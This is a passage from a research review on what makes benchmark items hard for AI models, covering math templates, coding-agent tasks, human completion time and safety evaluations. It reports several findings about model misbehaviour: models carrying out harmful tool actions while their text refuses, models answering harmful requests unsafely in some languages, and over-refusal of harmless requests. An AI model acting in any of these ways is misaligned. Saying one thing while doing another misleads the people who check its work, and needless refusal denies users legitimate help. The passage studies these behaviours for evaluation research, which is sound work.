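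The most direct way to test whether a feature is a radical is to write pairs of items that differ only in that feature. Pairing also makes the estimated effect more precise, because the two items share most of their residual, which cancels when one difficulty is subtracted from the other. Suppose item residuals have a standard deviation of 1 logit. Comparing 25 items that have a feature with 25 unrelated items that lack it gives a standard error of about 0.28 logits. With 25 pairs, if the effect of the change varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error is 0.1 logits.

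*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a feature can be incidental for people (it doesn't affect difficulty) but a radical for AI systems (it does). Its evidence comes from workplace tasks that a commercial model attempted alone. In one task, the materials contained two sentences hinting at what a careful worker should notice. The model mostly referred a decision to the person responsible for it when it had these hints, but without them it recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 of 10 runs.

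Conversely, the model handled two features that commonly make tasks harder for people. It got a multi-step calculation right in all 5 runs and noticed that two figures conflicted in all 10 runs of another task. With so few runs, these results are better evidence that a feature can matter than of how much it matters.

### Templates that change more than names

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with slots for the names and numbers, and generating 50 variants of each. Models did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. That argument assumes that the new names and numbers were incidentals.

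The variants turned out to contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and fitted a mixed-effects regression for each one, roughly:

`correct ~ variant + number_size + (1 | template)`

Number size is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, so it rises with how many numbers there are and how many digits they have. Without this term, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant difference between originals and variants, and adding it removed the significance for four of those eight. Larger numbers also stopped having a significant effect when the models wrote a program to do the arithmetic, as we would expect if the arithmetic was the problem.

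A nonsignificant result doesn't mean there was no decline, especially with only 100 original questions. If most models declined slightly, their combined results could be good evidence of a real decline, but these models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. The safer conclusion is that the templates changed at least two things, and the original comparison can't show whether either caused the decline.

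Even variants that follow the same solution steps can differ greatly in difficulty. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the names, numbers and other details to fill into templates that were most likely to make a particular model fail. They measured how far a model's answer to each variant was from its correct answers to other variants, then changed one slot at a time to increase that distance. The variants they found lowered accuracy up to five times as much as randomly chosen ones did.

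The average effect of an incidental can therefore be small even when some combinations are much harder. But the search doesn't isolate a cause, because a difficult variant may differ from the original in several slots, and some numbers make the arithmetic harder. It also targets one model at a time, so the variants it finds may be no harder than usual for other models. The text of a question alone barely predicted failure. For Llama-3.1-8B, the question's perplexity (how improbable the model found the wording) predicted failure with an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.54.

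### Explanations proposed by a language model

Templates require someone to decide in advance what to vary. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose candidate causes instead. They used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from existing responses by up to 5,000 models. The questions came from GSM8K, logic and table-reading tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and WinoGrande, where the task is to decide which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to. They used one part of each dataset to generate explanations, another to select among them, and a third for the final test.

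In the first part, the researchers repeatedly gave Gemini 3.1 Pro either 20 hard and 20 easy questions or five pairs of one hard and one easy question, along with their answers and difficulties. They asked it to propose short yes-or-no properties that might explain the differences, such as "requires at least five arithmetic operations". Merging near-duplicates left between 127 and 233 candidate properties per dataset.

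A second model marked which questions had each property, in effect filling in a Q-matrix. The researchers then ran a regression that drops weak predictors on 100 random subsets of the second part and kept the properties it selected most often, which left 40 for GSM8K, 12 for BBH and 44 for WinoGrande. They used an ordinary regression on these properties to predict the difficulty of the test questions. The table compares its R² on those questions with that of RoBERTa, a small neural network fine-tuned to predict difficulty from the text.

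| Predictor | GSM8K | BBH | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed explanations | 0.373 | 0.580 | 0.090 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.362 | 0.646 | −0.038 |
| Both together | 0.468 | 0.654 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

On GSM8K, the readable explanations do about as well as the network, with a difference that is tiny for 200 test questions. Combining the two works clearly better than using either alone, so the explanations contain information that the network missed. On BBH, the explanations do somewhat worse than the network. Neither method explains much on WinoGrande, where Cui and colleagues estimate that people's judgments of which questions are harder would reach an R² of only about 0.45.

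GSM8K questions in which later calculations use intermediate results were on average 1.5 logits harder than the rest. Questions that require working out a rate, ratio or percentage were 2.0 logits harder than those that don't. But these are simple differences between groups of questions, and the groups can differ in other ways. In BBH, for example, questions with many plausible answer options were 0.65 logits harder, and puzzles about ordering five or seven objects were 1.37 logits harder than other questions. A puzzle about seven objects also has seven options, so we can't tell from these figures whether the options add any difficulty of their own.

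### Editing the questions

To test whether the proposed properties cause difficulty, Cui and colleagues had a language model edit questions from GSM8K and BBH to add or remove one of them. Two other models then solved each edited question and checked that the intended property had changed. The researchers gave the accepted questions to 17 models for GSM8K and 16 for BBH, and compared the results with those recorded for the original questions.

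| Edit | Number of edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | Edits that worked as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | −15.3 | 71% |
| GSM8K, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 | 92% |
| BBH, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 | 78% |
| BBH, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 | 85% |

In logits, the changes are roughly 0.7 and 1.4 for GSM8K and 1.0 and 1.2 for BBH. The average change was in the intended direction for every property that had accepted edits.

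One of the edits was meant to make a question harder by requiring the model to keep track of at least four kinds of thing. In the original, a shopper buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, and the model has to find the total cost from the prices. The edited version adds three shirts at $15 each, which raises the answer from $243 to $288. Along with a fourth kind of thing, this adds a multiplication, an addition and more text. If more models fail the new question, any of these could be the reason. A better comparison would include a version with four kinds of clothing and no extra arithmetic, perhaps one in which the shirts are free.

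Other differences between the originals and the edited questions could have affected accuracy. Many of the models may have seen the originals in training, in which case almost any edit could make a question harder. The checking step could instead have made the edited questions easier than the originals, because two models had to solve every edited question, whereas an original could be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. The results on the originals came from old records, possibly with different prompts or grading.

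Each of these problems would tend to shift accuracy in the same direction for all edits. None of them alone can easily explain why accuracy fell after one kind of edit and rose after the other, so these opposite shifts are good evidence that the edits changed difficulty. The sizes of the shifts are less trustworthy. Placebo edits, which change only the names and go through the same checks, would measure how much accuracy shifts when no proposed cause changes, but Cui and colleagues report none.

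The averages also test some explanations better than others. Three of the ten properties tested on GSM8K accounted for 91 of the 141 edits meant to make questions harder, and one property accounted for 25 of the 51 meant to make them easier. The models all had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and many, such as TinyLlama and Llama 3, were several years old. Adding a fourth item of clothing to a question might not lower the accuracy of a model that solves nearly every GSM8K question.

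Cui and colleagues used accuracy instead of re-estimating difficulty because they couldn't rerun thousands of models. If the Rasch model holds, lower accuracy in a fixed group of models means higher difficulty, so changes in accuracy still indicate whether an item became harder or easier.

### Wrong answer keys that look like difficulty

Among the top explanations for GSM8K, a wrong reference answer had the largest effect. Questions that Gemini marked as having one were 3.7 logits harder than the others. Only two test questions (1%) were marked this way, so the exact figure is unreliable. But an effect of this size is plausible, because a model that solves such a question correctly gets a score of 0. Two questions this much harder than the rest would account for about 4% of the variance in difficulty.

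The Rasch model can only treat these failures as difficulty, since it assumes that a sufficiently able model will almost certainly succeed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a four-parameter model that drops this assumption:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

Here c is the success rate of very weak models and d is the success rate that very strong models approach. A hard question with a correct key should have d near 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models agree with it less often, and d may be near 0. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better.

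They applied this to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabeled. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items they didn't flag. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, was right for 91.5% of its top 200.

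However, GPT-5.4 classified items as mislabeled by combining the judgments of several strong models. If those models make the same error, both the method and GPT-5.4 can flag a correct answer key as wrong, so human checks are important. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), reviewers inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of several benchmarks, including GSM8K, and confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of them. Some of the flawed questions had ambiguous wording or grading faults instead of a wrong key.

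Even a few wrong answer keys can distort the weight of a rare feature. If 10% of the questions that involve converting units have wrong keys, each wrong key adds 3.7 logits, and no other questions have wrong keys, unit conversion will seem to add 0.37 logits even if it has no effect on difficulty. Correcting a key would lower the question's measured difficulty, so in an experiment a wrong key would count as a cause, even though it doesn't make the question harder to solve. Researchers should therefore correct wrong keys before interpreting any weights.

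## What makes a coding task hard for an AI agent?

An item for a coding agent has more parts than a question and an answer key. SWE-bench, for example, takes its items from projects on GitHub. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), each item includes a report of a problem, called an issue, the change that developers later made, and tests that fail before the change and pass after it. The agent receives the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It can search the code, edit files and run programs before it submits its own change, which the benchmark scores by running the tests.

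The repository is the input. The issue is mostly the query, since it describes what should change, though an error message in it is also input. The hidden tests and the developers' own fix, called the reference solution, belong to the scoring, and the agent never sees them. Hidden tests can still make an item harder, for example by checking behavior that the issue doesn't mention. The reference solution usually can't, because replacing it with a shorter one wouldn't change the agent's task or score.

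The agent being tested is a model combined with a scaffold, so the same model may solve more tasks with better search tools or clearer instructions.

### Predicting difficulty from the parts of a task

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted agents' success on four benchmarks. Agents repair real software in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had checked, and in the harder SWE-bench Pro. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they carry out tasks in a computer terminal. In GSO, they must make a program run at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

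They used the two-stage method, starting with Rasch difficulties. The second stage was ridge regression, which predicts those difficulties from the tasks' features by choosing the weights w and constant c that minimize

Σ_j (β_j − c − Σ_k w_k f_jk)² + λ Σ_k w_k²

Here f_jk is the value of feature k for task j. The last term penalizes large weights, which keeps a regression with many features from fitting noise. The penalty also shrinks the weights and spreads an effect across correlated features, so we shouldn't read a single weight as the number of logits a feature adds. Fitting abilities and weights together gave similar accuracy.

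The features were 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of them after reading the issue, tests and reference solution. These 12 ratings include how specific the error description is, how much specialized knowledge the task requires, how hard a fix is to verify and how complex the code change is. GPT-5.4 explored each repository and rated the other three features: the size of the codebase, how localized the fix is likely to be, and the complexity of the programming languages involved. As an alternative to the ratings, the researchers computed an embedding of the issue and the reference solution, adapting the method that Truong and colleagues used for ordinary questions.

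The table shows the AUC on tasks that the regression had not seen.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: each agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 15 ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Ratings and embedding | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Upper bound: Rasch model fitted to all responses | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

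The baseline's AUC is well above 0.5 because it is computed over strong and weak agents together. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows how misleading this pooling can be. In its data from 17 agent benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. The 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't be compared with ADeLe's 0.838 on new items, which was computed separately for each model.

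The upper bound is also too high, because the Rasch model was fitted to the same responses it was predicting. When Ge and colleagues held out a random fifth of the responses and fitted the model to the rest, which included other responses to the same tasks, its AUC was about 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.875 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.814 on GSO. Against these fairer bounds, the features provide a little over half of the possible improvement on SWE-bench Verified and about half on SWE-bench Pro. On GSO, the features predict almost as well as actual responses do, largely because the responses to GSO tasks give such imprecise estimates of difficulty.

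### What the hidden parts add

To find out which parts of a task are informative, the researchers started with ratings based on the issue or task statement and added the other sources one at a time. They reselected the 15 most useful ratings at each step, so the last row differs slightly from the table above.

| Information used for the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
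|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The statement provides nearly all the information on Terminal-Bench but none on GSO, where its AUC of 0.710 is no better than the baseline. The sources also overlap in the information they provide. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the reference solution from the full set lowers the AUC only from 0.845 to 0.833, and removing the tests or the repository lowers it even less.

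Ge and colleagues caution that these results can't show whether the added sources create difficulty or only reveal difficulty already in the statement. They lean toward the first explanation because their ratings cover properties that the statement doesn't describe. For the reference solution, a third explanation seems more likely, which is that it reveals difficulty created by the issue and the repository together. For example, if an issue says that a sorting function fails on empty lists, the fix might take one line or a redesign of three modules, depending on the code, and the reference solution shows which.

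GSO is an exception because the expert's solution sets the speed the agent has to reach. A faster reference solution makes the item harder even if the program and the instructions stay the same. This may partly explain why including the solution raises the AUC so much there, from 0.728 to 0.774. An experiment could settle the question for tests by giving agents the same issue and repository and varying how strict the tests are.

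The distinction matters less to a benchmark designer, who has the tests and usually a solution for every draft task. A developer deciding whether to give an agent a new bug has only the issue and the repository, so the relevant figure on SWE-bench Verified is 0.797.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

For comparisons across benchmarks, Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into two parts:

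P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)))

Two leaderboards rarely include the same agent, but they often share models or scaffolds. The sum lets researchers put such leaderboards on one scale. It can also predict results for a new pairing of model and scaffold if the data include each of them in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC for new pairings was 0.930, compared with 0.852 when using only each task's average success rate.

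This is weaker evidence for adding the two abilities than it appears. Using the larger or the smaller of the two alone, instead of their sum, lowered the AUC on held-out responses only slightly, from 0.939 to 0.937. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data appeared only once, so the estimate for each of those includes the effect of anything peculiar to its one pairing with a model, such as the developer having trained the model to use that scaffold's tools.

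*DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) provides more direct evidence that scaffolds leave the order of difficulty mostly unchanged. It compares each task's failure rate across groups of agents, drawn from 125 that had attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks' failure rates among the 41 agents using one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, had a rank correlation of 0.914 with those among the 84 agents using others. The correlation was 0.921 between earlier and later submissions and 0.894 between stronger and weaker agents. A better scaffold therefore seems to help with most tasks, though it could still matter much more for a few.

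Predicting a new pairing's ability can also reduce the number of tasks needed to test it. Before the agent had attempted any task, the prediction was off by 0.79 logits on average. Matching that accuracy without the prediction took about 10 randomly chosen tasks. After roughly 40 tasks, the prediction no longer gave an advantage.

### A benchmark that no agent has attempted

Predictions are much less accurate for a wholly new benchmark. Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth:

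| Predictor | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the model's success rate elsewhere | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| 15 ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Ratings and embedding | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Upper bound | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The ratings transfer better than the embedding, and adding the embedding makes them worse. ADeLe's ratings also had their advantage on new benchmarks.

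Some of the improvement over the baseline probably does not come from the tasks' features. A model's raw success rate depends on which benchmarks it has attempted, and the Rasch model corrects for that. In the earlier test on SWE-bench Pro, predictions based only on each agent's average success there, with no information about the tasks, had an AUC of 0.656. The ratings' AUC of 0.696 is only 0.04 higher. The comparison is rough because the two tests use somewhat different agents and ability estimates, but it suggests that the predicted order of task difficulty is poor.

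Krsteski and Meyer predicted how hard each of 5,230 tasks was relative to others in its benchmark, using text length, embeddings and how uncertain small language models were about each next word of a written reasoning process. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 on unseen benchmarks. Predictions with a correlation of 0.225 would pick the harder of two tasks about 58% of the time.

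A designer could use such predictions to spread a first batch of drafts across a range of difficulty, but shouldn't discard individual tasks because of them. Running agents on the drafts may also be fairly cheap. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, or up to $1 per task. At that price, ten agents could attempt 100 drafts for at most $1,000, probably much less than the drafts cost to write. Prediction saves more when each attempt takes hours or when there are tens of thousands of candidates. Testing agents on some of the drafts also improves predictions for the rest. On SWE-bench Pro, the best AUC was 0.763 when the training data included other tasks from the benchmark and 0.696 when it didn't.

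### Scattered changes and unclear issues

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used 54 features that a program can compute without relying on a language model's judgment. Their data cover 45,769 tasks that one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, attempted up to eight times each. They predicted whether the agent would solve a task at least once, so the proper baseline here is an AUC of 0.5.

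Features of the reference solution alone gave an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.839 for features of the repository and 0.599 for features of the issue text. Combining all three gave 0.863. The most important features were the number of deleted lines, the number of separate places the solution edits, and the distance between those places. The agent failed more often when the edits were spread out.

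The result for repositories may be misleading. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 tasks each, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random. Most test tasks therefore had others from the same repository in the training data, which causes the same problem as splitting questions about one passage between training and test data. A repository's exact size and number of directories can identify it almost as well as its name.

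In *DARE*, repository features did far worse. Lee and colleagues used 151 features to predict the share of agents that fail each of 2,594 tasks from SWE-bench and the newer SWE-bench-Live. They trained on three sets of tasks and predicted failure rates on the fourth. The table shows how each feature group's contribution to the prediction correlated with the actual failure rate.

| Feature group | Rank correlation with failure rate |
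|---|---|
| Size and structure of the required change | 0.41 |
| Gap between the issue and the solution | 0.35 |
| Size and structure of the tests | 0.34 |
| Clues to where the change belongs | 0.26 |
| Combinations of features from different groups | 0.20 |
| Issue text | 0.05 |
| Repository structure and history | 0.03 |

The original SWE-bench has only 12 repositories, which leaves little variation in repository size to learn from. So 0.03 may be too low an estimate of how much repositories matter, just as 0.839 is probably too high.

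In both studies, the length, grammar and layout of the issue are weak predictors of difficulty. The issue's content is still useful, as Claude's ratings based only on the issue raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.718 to 0.786. A language model can recognize that a two-line report describes a subtle timing bug, which a program can't do by counting pronouns. The gap between issue and solution, which includes how many of the names in the solution also appear in the issue, partly captures the same information.

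Al-Haque and Johnson also report that wording matters more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one text feature was among the five largest contributors to the prediction for 70% of those tasks, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. But a task gets a medium prediction when the features of its solution and repository have small effects or cancel out, so text features could rank higher for these tasks without having a larger effect.

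When *DARE* used all its features to predict failure rates, the rank correlations between predicted and actual rates were 0.476 to 0.621. The correlation was lowest on SWE-bench-Live, the only set that didn't come from the original SWE-bench, so that result is the best guide to accuracy on new tasks. SWE-bench Verified had the highest correlation, but its predicted failure rates were still off by 25 percentage points on average.

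Lee and colleagues then gave an agent help on nine hard tasks, matching the help to the feature group that contributed most to each task's predicted difficulty. If the required change was large, for example, they pointed out other code that might need updating. The agent's success rate rose from 54.7% to 79.6%. This is promising, but nine tasks is a small sample, and useful hints can raise success even when they don't address the main cause of difficulty.

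### Human completion time

How long a task takes a person is one of the best single predictors of how hard it is for agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that models at the time solved nearly all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated difficulty with the 2PL model and compared it with human time on 170 METR tasks. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task that takes people ten times as long is about 2.8 units harder.

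That R² is high partly because the tasks range so widely, from single computer operations to research projects. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, the times predicted from difficulty had an R² of only 0.45, even though Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model solved.

The line also isn't straight everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an explanatory item response model to 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models:

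difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + residual

A family is a group of similar tasks, and f is a flexible curve that can rise but not fall. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time does little to predict which task in that interval is harder for a model. Many ordinary bug fixes take about that long. SWE-bench Verified labels its tasks with four time bands, and two of them, under 15 minutes and 15 minutes to an hour, overlap with the interval.

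The flat stretch may reflect METR's choice of tasks more than the effect of task length. METR (2026) points out that its roughly 230 tasks also differ in topic and "messiness", so the results depend on which kinds of task are common at each length. If the 5-minute tasks are unusually hard for models and the 25-minute tasks are routine programming, the curve will be flat between them even if extra length makes each kind of task harder.

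It also takes a lot of work to measure how long a task takes a person. METR typically needed about four people to attempt each task, and for 29% of tasks it had to use an expert's estimate. Asking a language model to estimate the time takes less work but is less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were poor at telling the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks apart. Even an exact time doesn't show why a task is slow. A person may need three hours because the fix is spread over many files or because there is a lot of simple code to type, and the typing is much less of a problem for an agent.

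Task length is clearly not the only thing that affects difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human, its repeated runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so agents reliably solve some tasks and reliably fail others of the same length. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, but it is still unclear which aspects of messiness are responsible. Some aspects can't be studied with the existing tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that all the tasks in one of its suites are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration.

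## Can the difficulty of safety items be explained the same way?

In a safety evaluation, the item is usually a harmful request, and the model scores 1 for a safe response, meaning it refuses or otherwise avoids helping. The formulas stay the same, but ability θ stands for the model's robustness, and a "hard" item is one that draws unsafe responses even from fairly robust models.

### What counts as hard

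A safety item's difficulty reflects how often models respond to it unsafely, not how severe the potential harm is. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages. Responses were safe 97.8% of the time when a request sought personal information, but only 86.9% of the time when it concerned terrorism or organized crime. That makes the terrorism and organized crime requests about 1.9 logits harder, although most people would want models to be strictest with them.

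A model can also respond safely because it lacks a skill. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six benchmarks, one of which consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A wrong answer counts as safe, so the most "able" model is the one that knows the least, and a question that every model answers correctly counts as extremely hard.

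To tell caution from incompetence, evaluators can add harmless tasks that need the same skills. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lumen-bench*, which gives models clearly unethical workplace requests and the software tools to carry them out. They paired 11 of the requests with legitimate tasks that use the same tools, and models completed 82.8% of the legitimate ones. So models may have behaved safely in some cases because they couldn't use the tools properly.

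Some items in safety benchmarks are harmless. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as mostly or entirely harmless in their wording, including a request about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. If the scoring counts helping with such a request as a violation, the item will look hard because sensible models will help and be marked wrong, much as a wrong answer key makes a math problem look hard.

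Finally, refusing more often raises a model's scores on some safety benchmarks and lowers them on others. OR-Bench-Hard, one of the eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model succeeds by answering them. Models' abilities on it have correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on two benchmarks that reward refusal. A model that refused everything would pass every item on those two benchmarks and fail every item on OR-Bench-Hard.

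### The judge helps determine the difficulty

Most safety scores come from another AI model that reads the response and decides whether it was safe. In a pilot study, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, had two such judges score the same Gemini responses. One judge called 6.4% of the responses unsafe and the other 17.4%. Switching from the first judge to the second therefore made the items about 1.1 logits harder on average.

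If a stricter judge makes every item harder by the same number of logits, only the explanatory model's constant changes and the feature weights stay the same. In the pilot, the estimated effect of translating one part of a request was similar with the two judges, at 11.5 and 9.9 percentage points. The feature weights can be distorted if a judge's errors depend on a feature, for example if it misses violations in one language.

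In the pilot, judges agreed more about whether a response was a refusal than about whether it gave useful help with the harmful request. Cohen's kappa was above 0.95 for refusal, but only 0.47 for Gemini and 0.21 for DeepSeek for unsafe help. Part of the gap may be because unsafe responses were rare, which makes kappa unstable. In the main experiment, where they were more common, kappa for unsafe help rose to 0.88. In an audit of 185 responses, the two judges matched the human verdict on refusal for 182 and 183 responses, and on unsafe help for 178 and 177.

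Refusal is thus the more reliable score, but a model can refuse in words and still cause harm with its tools. Bonás and colleagues counted 16,822 cases in which a model used a tool in a way that could change something. In 8.57% of them, according to their judge, the model carried out the harmful request while refusing or objecting in its text. A judge that read only the text could score some of these as successful refusals, so the same item would be harder when scored on models' actions than on their text.

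Scores can also change when evaluators repeat the test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected responses from the same models again and found that scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another. The first benchmark uses a trained classifier to judge responses. The second measures how similar a response is to reference answers, so a small change in wording can move a response across the scoring threshold.

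### When almost every response is safe

Current models respond safely to most harmful requests, so there are few failures to base estimates on. On one benchmark in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models had safe response rates above 95%. The 2PL model spread those 67 over abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, placing two models with rates of 95.7% and 99.9% almost five units apart. Spagliardi and colleagues see this as extra resolution among the safest models, but the benchmark has 1,000 items, so the safest model failed only about one item. A second failure would have lowered its log-odds of a safe response by 0.7.

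The Rasch model can't assign a finite ability to an AI model that never fails, for the same reason it can't assign a finite difficulty to an item that no AI model solves. In *Lumen-bench*, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in 6,480 trials each. The regression on item features therefore excludes these three, and its weights describe only the less robust models.

Discrimination estimates are even more fragile with so few models. If an item happens to separate the safer models from the less safe ones perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the item's estimated discrimination grows, so the estimate has no upper limit. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme values. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split the models into two random halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and estimated their discrimination again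 in the other. The items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another without regularization, compared with 68% and 76% with it.

These estimates are useful for shortening tests, even though they don't explain why an item is hard. At each step, an adaptive test favors items that best distinguish between models near the tested model's current estimated ability. On AIR-Bench 2024, Spagliardi and colleagues used only 6 of 5,694 items to rank held-out models, and the rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for 6 random items. On the other benchmarks where the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90, it cut the number of items by at least 80%. But random items did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench the adaptive test never reached 0.90, while random items did with about 556. A short test that ranks models well may also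 skip items that nearly all models pass, even though a failure on one of them could be the most worrying result.

### Separating a request from its language

A typical safety item is a sentence or two with no document or image attached. The query is what the user wants, and the input is mostly the request's language, its wording and any instructions the developer has placed before it. Translating the same requests into several languages therefore produces a crossed design, in which each query appears in every language. Zhang and colleagues built an item response model for this design.

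They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four settings of how random the output is, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of the 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses. The chance that configuration j responds safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]))

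The first bracket is ability, which combines the configuration's robustness in English (θ_j) and the change in its robustness in language L (δ_jL). The second bracket is difficulty, which combines the request's hardness in English (β_i), the general difficulty of the language (γ_L), and a gap specific to this request in this language (τ_iL). As in the 2PL model, a_i is the item's discrimination. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

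Suppose a_i is 1, a configuration has a robustness of 1.0 in English, and a request has a hardness of −1.0. The chance of a safe response in English is 88%. In another language, the configuration might be 0.2 logits less robust and requests in general 0.3 logits harder, which lowers the chance to 82%. If this request also has a gap τ of 1.2 logits, the chance falls to 57%. This gap is a form of differential item functioning (DIF).

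The responses alone can't determine all of these numbers, because adding 1 to a language's general difficulty and subtracting 1 from every request's gap in that language would leave all the probabilities the same. Zhang and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they choose as anchor items the 40 requests whose difficulty and discrimination differ least between English and the other languages, and hold their gaps close to zero. The language's general difficulty can then be estimated from the anchors, and the other requests can be compared with them. Second, they use a "horseshoe" prior, which assumes that most gaps are near zero and a few are large. It pulls small estimates toward zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

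This way of choosing anchors works only when the assumption behind it holds. In simulations with a realistic mix of gaps, where 40% of requests had one, about 17% of the chosen anchors had gaps, compared with 40% of anchors chosen at random. But when half of all requests were harder by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random, because the method treated the widespread gap as normal for the language.

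Anchors also can't separate a language's difficulty from a loss of robustness that all the models share. Adding 1 to γ_L and to every δ_jL for that language leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the split between the two depends on the model's other assumptions. The estimates of δ average −0.26 outside English, so γ alone understates how much less safe models are in other languages.

### Some models are least safe in English

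Earlier research had mostly found that models are less safe in languages with little training data. Many GPT configurations fitted that pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe responses in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

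Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so these 22 configurations are not independent findings. When only one configuration per model is counted, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. Misunderstanding the request explains little of Grok's pattern, since only 2.2% of its responses in the four languages checked showed signs of it. On XSafety, a second set of requests, a similar share of configurations (22 of 53) were least safe in English. These included eight GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail, so the pattern depends on the requests as well as the model.

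A regression with one weight for each language would average these opposite effects. Its weight for Bengali might be close to zero even though Bengali makes some models safer and others less safe.

### What explains the gaps?

Poor translation seems to explain little of the request-specific gaps. Automatic measures of translation quality correlate with the gaps at about −0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of their variance, and ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali show almost no correlation.

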